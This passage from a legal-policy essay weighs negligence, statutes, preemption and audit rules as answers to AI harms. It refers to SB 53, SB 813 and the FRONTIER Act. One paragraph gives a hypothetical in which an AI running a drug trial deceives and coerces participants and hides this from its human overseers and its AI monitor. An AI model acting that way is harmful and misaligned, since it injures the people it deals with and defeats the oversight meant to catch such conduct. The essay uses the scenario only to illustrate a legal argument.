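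| Content | Reasonable care | Approval or licence, incident reports, insurance for reactors | Risk assessment, documentation, security, incident reports; audits in Illinois | Compensation, even if the maker was careful |
| Timing | Applies from the start, but courts usually act after an injury | Before sale or operation, and afterwards | Before release, during use and partly during internal use | After an injury |
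| Enforcer | The injured person | FDA; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | European Commission, national authorities, state attorneys general | The injured person |
| Remedy | Damages, sometimes a court order | Refusal, recall, shutdown, fines; insurance money after a nuclear accident | Fines; in the EU also restriction or withdrawal | Damages |
| Gaps | Most purely financial loss; carelessness nobody can prove | Products without a medical purpose; nuclear losses above the cap | Smaller developers; in the states, harm to a few people; no compensation | Companies' losses; purely financial loss; non-commercial open-source software |

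### A wrong dose from a diagnostic device

Suppose a company starts selling a new device to European hospitals in September 2028, once the postponed duties apply. The device reads blood tests and recommends a dose of a blood thinner. It relies on a general-purpose model that another company developed and runs on its own servers. The model misplaces a decimal point, and the device recommends ten times the correct dose. A nurse gives that dose to a patient in Utrecht, who has a severe haemorrhage but survives.

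The device maker has the most statutory duties because it gave the model a medical purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires an independent body to certify software that guides treatment before it can be sold, which also makes the device a high-risk AI system. The maker should have treated a wrong dose as an obvious risk, tested for it and added a safeguard, perhaps a rule that blocks any recommendation above a safe maximum. It must also report the accident to the authorities within 15 days. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and have competent staff supervise the device, and a nurse who saw a tenfold dose might have questioned it.

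The developer has far fewer duties towards this patient. It must give the device maker documentation on the model's abilities and limits, and the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the maker needs. If the model is in the systemic-risk group, the developer must also comply with article 55. But the definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers only risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale", so one wrong dose does not qualify. A faulty update that caused the same error in every hospital using the model would come much closer to qualifying. Even then, the American state statutes would not help the patient, because a dosing mistake does not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from human control.

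To seek compensation, the patient would start with the Product Liability Directive. A tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction, so a Dutch court would probably presume that the device was defective unless its maker could show otherwise. The maker could not avoid liability by blaming its supplier. The developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it showed that the defect came from the device's design. The developer would argue that its documentation warned of arithmetic errors and that any sensible device would cap the dose. The device maker might answer that the model had made no such errors until the developer changed it without notice. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from either one and leave them to divide the cost.

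Under the general duty, she would have to prove that one of them was careless. The *Kelderluik* factors would count heavily against the device maker, because a nurse in a busy ward may well trust the number on the screen and a dose limit costs almost nothing. The developer was probably careless if it had seen the model misplace decimals in tests and kept that from a customer it knew was making medical devices. If it had disclosed the problem, it probably was not careless, though it might still have to pay under the directive.

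The hospital also loses money when it withdraws 40 of the devices and cancels a week of clinics. It cannot claim under the directive because it is not a natural person and its loss is purely financial. It would have to rely on its contract with the device maker, and it has none with the developer.

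## What happens when the general duty and a statute both apply?

A statute can affect the general duty of care in four ways. Breaking the statute may prove that a company was careless, and obeying it may help show that the company was careful. The statute can also remove the duty for some claims, or rewrite it. By late 2026 no American AI statute had removed the duty for frontier companies, but Congress was debating how far federal law should override state AI laws.

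### Breaking a statute as proof of carelessness

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Cardozo held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights a statute required, and without an excuse, was "negligence in itself". A car had hit the buggy near Tarrytown, New York, in 1915 and killed its driver. The ruling hurt his widow's claim against the car's driver, because her husband had broken the statute.

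Lawyers call this rule negligence per se. Section 14 of the Restatement limits it to accidents of the kind the statute is meant to prevent, and to victims it is meant to protect. An English court applied the first limit in *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had broken an order to keep animals in pens, and the sea washed sheep off the deck. The sheep's owner lost the case because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

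States differ in how much weight they give to the violation of a statute. In some, it is only evidence of carelessness. California presumes carelessness but lets the defendant show that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. The claimant must always prove that the violation caused the injury.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute, so the Act gives injured people no claim of their own. Negligence per se does not require one, because the claimant sues for negligence and uses the statute to show breach. The harder problem is that most of the Act's duties concern publishing and reporting. A company that publishes its safety framework a month late violates the Act, but the delay will rarely injure anyone.

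The duty to comply with that framework is more useful to claimants. Suppose a developer's framework requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, and a manager ignores the rule. A thief copies the weights and uses the model in an attack that kills 60 hospital patients. Their families could argue that the company broke SB 53 and that the Act aims to prevent this kind of catastrophe. A parent suing over one teenager's suicide could not make that argument, because the Act does not target single deaths.

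The company would have a good argument even against the hospital families. Courts defer to a statute because elected lawmakers chose the standard, but the company wrote this rule itself. Companies would also promise less if every broken promise automatically counted as carelessness. A court could sensibly treat the broken rule like any other internal company rule, as evidence of carelessness but not conclusive proof.

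Germany has a broader version. Under section 823(2) of its Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or carelessly breaks a law intended to protect another person must pay for the resulting damage. Compensation can cover purely financial loss, which section 823(1) does not. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that European vehicle-approval rules protect individual car buyers as well as the environment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had previously refused such claims, then let buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software recover between 5% and 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been careless.

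The EU AI Act gives nobody a right to sue for compensation, but a German court could treat some of its rules in the same way, most likely the duties for high-risk systems, because the Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. If it did, a woman wrongly refused a loan because of a badly built credit-scoring system could claim for her financial loss once those duties apply. The company would argue that the Act relies on public authorities for enforcement and gives individuals little more than a right to complain or, for some decisions, to receive an explanation. That argument may fail, because the diesel rules also relied on public authorities. Article 55, on systemic risk, is a weaker basis for a claim because it protects the public at large. No known German ruling has decided either question.

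### Obeying a statute as evidence of care

In 1969 a four-year-old girl in Minnesota reached across an electric stove and her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the flammability test required by federal law. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980), Minnesota's supreme court still upheld an award of $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages against the fabric's maker, which had known how easily it burned.

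Under the general rule in section 16 of the Restatement, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to exceed the legal minimum, which regulators may be slow to update.

How much weight evidence of compliance carries depends on what the statute required. If a law told developers to run a particular test for hacking ability, a company that ran it and passed would have a strong answer to a claim that it should have tested differently. SB 53 requires no such test, and developers write their own frameworks, so complying with it proves little. The European code of practice is more specific, so following it should carry more weight, even before an American jury.

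Statutes can also conflict with the precaution a claimant wants. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained at a December debate that some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. Under section 16, a company is not careless for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. But the company would still have to show that no lawful age check was available.

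### When federal law displaces the duty

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including judge-made negligence law. Lawyers call this preemption. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure on its label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic.

The catheter had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. The 1976 medical device law bars states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the duty of care is such a requirement. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury demanding a safer catheter would disrupt the federal scheme as much as a state regulation would. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements.

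A year later the Court reached the opposite result for a prescription drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The agency had approved the drug's label, but Congress had written no similar clause for prescription drugs, and the Court let her keep her award for inadequate warnings. An AI company that wants Medtronic's protection would therefore need Congress to enact a preemption clause, or have to show that a state claim conflicted with federal law.

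Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal government's main moves so far, none of which is a statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state AI laws that conflict with it.

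The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel state law in this way. It is right about the executive order, which cannot repeal a state statute or a common-law duty. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only under power that Congress gave it, and a policy statement is weak evidence of that power.

Federal pressure can still change what states enact. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's challenges to the act. In Utah, a bill on frontier models passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither event removed that state's general duty.

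Congress has been reluctant to go further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading bill in late 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

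According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause targets statutes such as SB 53, and the bill preserves "generally applicable laws". Negligence law is generally applicable, so most claims should survive. A developer might still argue that a verdict blaming it for skipping an outside audit imposes the kind of obligation the bill forbids. That argument is not frivolous after *Riegel*, and the summary does not mention injury claims.

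A federal statute that preserves state law in general terms does not always save a state claim either. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had a driver's airbag. The federal car safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice between airbags and other devices. If a federal agency approved several ways of guarding model weights, a developer could make the same argument against a claim that it should have used a particular one. Congress could prevent this by expressly preserving negligence claims over precautions that federal rules make optional.

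On 19 November, Trahan's office proposed changing the bill so that state laws more protective than the federal rules would survive. The full text of the change had not appeared by the end of the month. Schruers's trade group wants one national standard instead, and counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But negligence law also varies from state to state, and a national standard would not change that unless it overrode injury claims. If it did, victims would need another source of compensation.

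### Writing the duty down, or excusing companies from it

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have written into statute a "duty to take reasonable care" against critical harm (quoted in Choi). The bill listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken that care, including the quality of its safety protocol and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and made these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

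Even if the general duty already applies, a statute that repeats it can add something. SB 1047 would have removed doubt about whether a duty existed for the harms it covered, and the attorney general could have enforced it. It would not have helped much with negligence per se, since a claimant would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care to prove the violation. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later introduced SB 53 and said that it focused on transparency rather than liability, according to Fortune (2025).

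The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by classing AI systems as products and letting injured people and governments sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and financial injury, so it could help both the minor and the defrauded customer in Ramakrishnan's examples. States could keep stronger rules. The bill had not become law as of late 2026.

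Other proposals would protect companies that accept outside checks. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to negligence claims over a data breach if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. California's SB 813 began with a similar bargain for AI. In its early form, private organisations licensed by the state would have certified developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have been a defence to injury and property claims unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. A certified company could therefore have defeated such a claim even if it had been careless.

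The bargain then weakened. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an earlier summary under which certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. Claimants must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have mattered most to those relying on Ramakrishnan's rule that a clear malfunction gets a case to the jury. They might then have needed further evidence to rebut it.

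The version Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. This rule is close to section 16. The Act also creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of those standards, and does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors, so the audit provision will probably matter little before then.

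Without legal protection, a developer has less reason to volunteer for an audit, which may reveal problems that a claimant can later use against it. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies with protection may stop improving once they meet the required standard. That is the greater danger in a field where the standards are still new. Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad, unconditional shield like Section 230 and are wary even of conditional ones.

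Under the text of the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published, nobody could sue a federally licensed auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. This protection might persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but it would also remove most of the financial penalty for a careless audit, and auditors depend on the developers for their fees.

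### Should liability or regulation lead?

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps in regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Tort cases often take years and usually end in settlements, so courts develop rules slowly. Liability also depends on companies judging their own risks sensibly. If five developers estimate the danger of a similar model, the one that most underestimates it will be the most eager to release, and the threat of damages will not restrain a company that does not expect to cause harm. A rule that every developer must follow avoids that problem.

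They still want both, partly because a single agency is easier for an industry to influence than judges and juries in 50 states.

Weil would reverse the order. He compares AI risk with pollution, which economists usually want the polluter to pay for. A carbon tax works because officials can measure emissions, but nobody can measure the risk a laboratory creates each month, so he would hold companies liable when their systems do harm.

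He replies that if juries cannot estimate catastrophic risk, neither can regulators, who must make their estimates earlier and with less evidence. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. By the time the injured participants sue, the jury knows what the system did, whereas a regulator approving it beforehand would have had to guess what it would do.

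Weil also doubts that regulators could write adequate rules. They are good at making companies adopt known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He cites nuclear power as a warning, arguing that American regulation almost entirely stopped its growth even though engineers knew how to run plants safely.

A jury has better information, though, only after somebody has been harmed. Weil also accepts that liability cannot deal well with election interference, systems a government has taken over, or foreign states that steal a model despite a company's best efforts. He accepts, too, that countries may not enforce one another's judgments. He would use other measures for these problems.

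The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Weil asks legislatures to enact strict liability and punitive damages in advance rather than wait for judges, and he admits that his plan for compulsory insurance is partly regulation. They still disagree mainly about whether an official or someone with money at stake should decide if a model is safe enough.

### The penalty for knowing too much

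Ramakrishnan's fear that liability discourages companies from investigating risks affects both positions. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to study how often its chatbot strengthens users' delusions. If the study finds a serious problem, a future claimant can use it to show that the chatbot causes such harm and that the company knew. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. If the company never runs the study, the claimant has to find the evidence herself.

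Negligence law gives companies some reason to test, because failing to run an obvious test can itself be careless, and a company that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence. But it is hard to prove what a missing test would have found. Makers of cars and chemicals are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because society depends heavily on the companies to discover risks that nobody yet understands.

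Strict liability would not solve this. Claimants would no longer need to prove carelessness, but they would still need to prove causation, so a company would have even more to lose from a study showing that its model causes harm. Evidence of fault would also still affect punitive damages and jury awards for pain and suffering.

Liability may also make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets learns that its model has caused $20 billion of damage, and the trial is three years away. If it expects to lose, it has little left to protect, and rushing out a more powerful model might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection."

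Legislators could change some of these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and record risks, and treating that work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages against a developer that harmed someone and had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, executives who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He doubts any of this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require investigation before harm occurs and let independent people check that work.

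One reply is that the companies already publish alarming findings about their own models, including the biological and hacking abilities that Ramakrishnan cites, so fear of lawsuits does not silence them completely. But outsiders cannot tell what the companies chose not to study. Weil's insurance scheme is a better answer because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not run the tests, though this would work only if insurers knew which tests to ask for.

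The newer statutes supply part of what Ramakrishnan wants, because Europe requires testing of the most capable models and Illinois will require audits. But a report required by statute can still become evidence against the company. The FRONTIER Act would exempt audit reports from public-records requests, although a claimant could still ask for the full report in a lawsuit. In aviation, by contrast, American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages suit, but claimants can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI audits could encourage companies to be frank with their auditors. It should cover only the auditor's conclusions, because the company's own test results may be the only proof available to a person injured by an opaque model.
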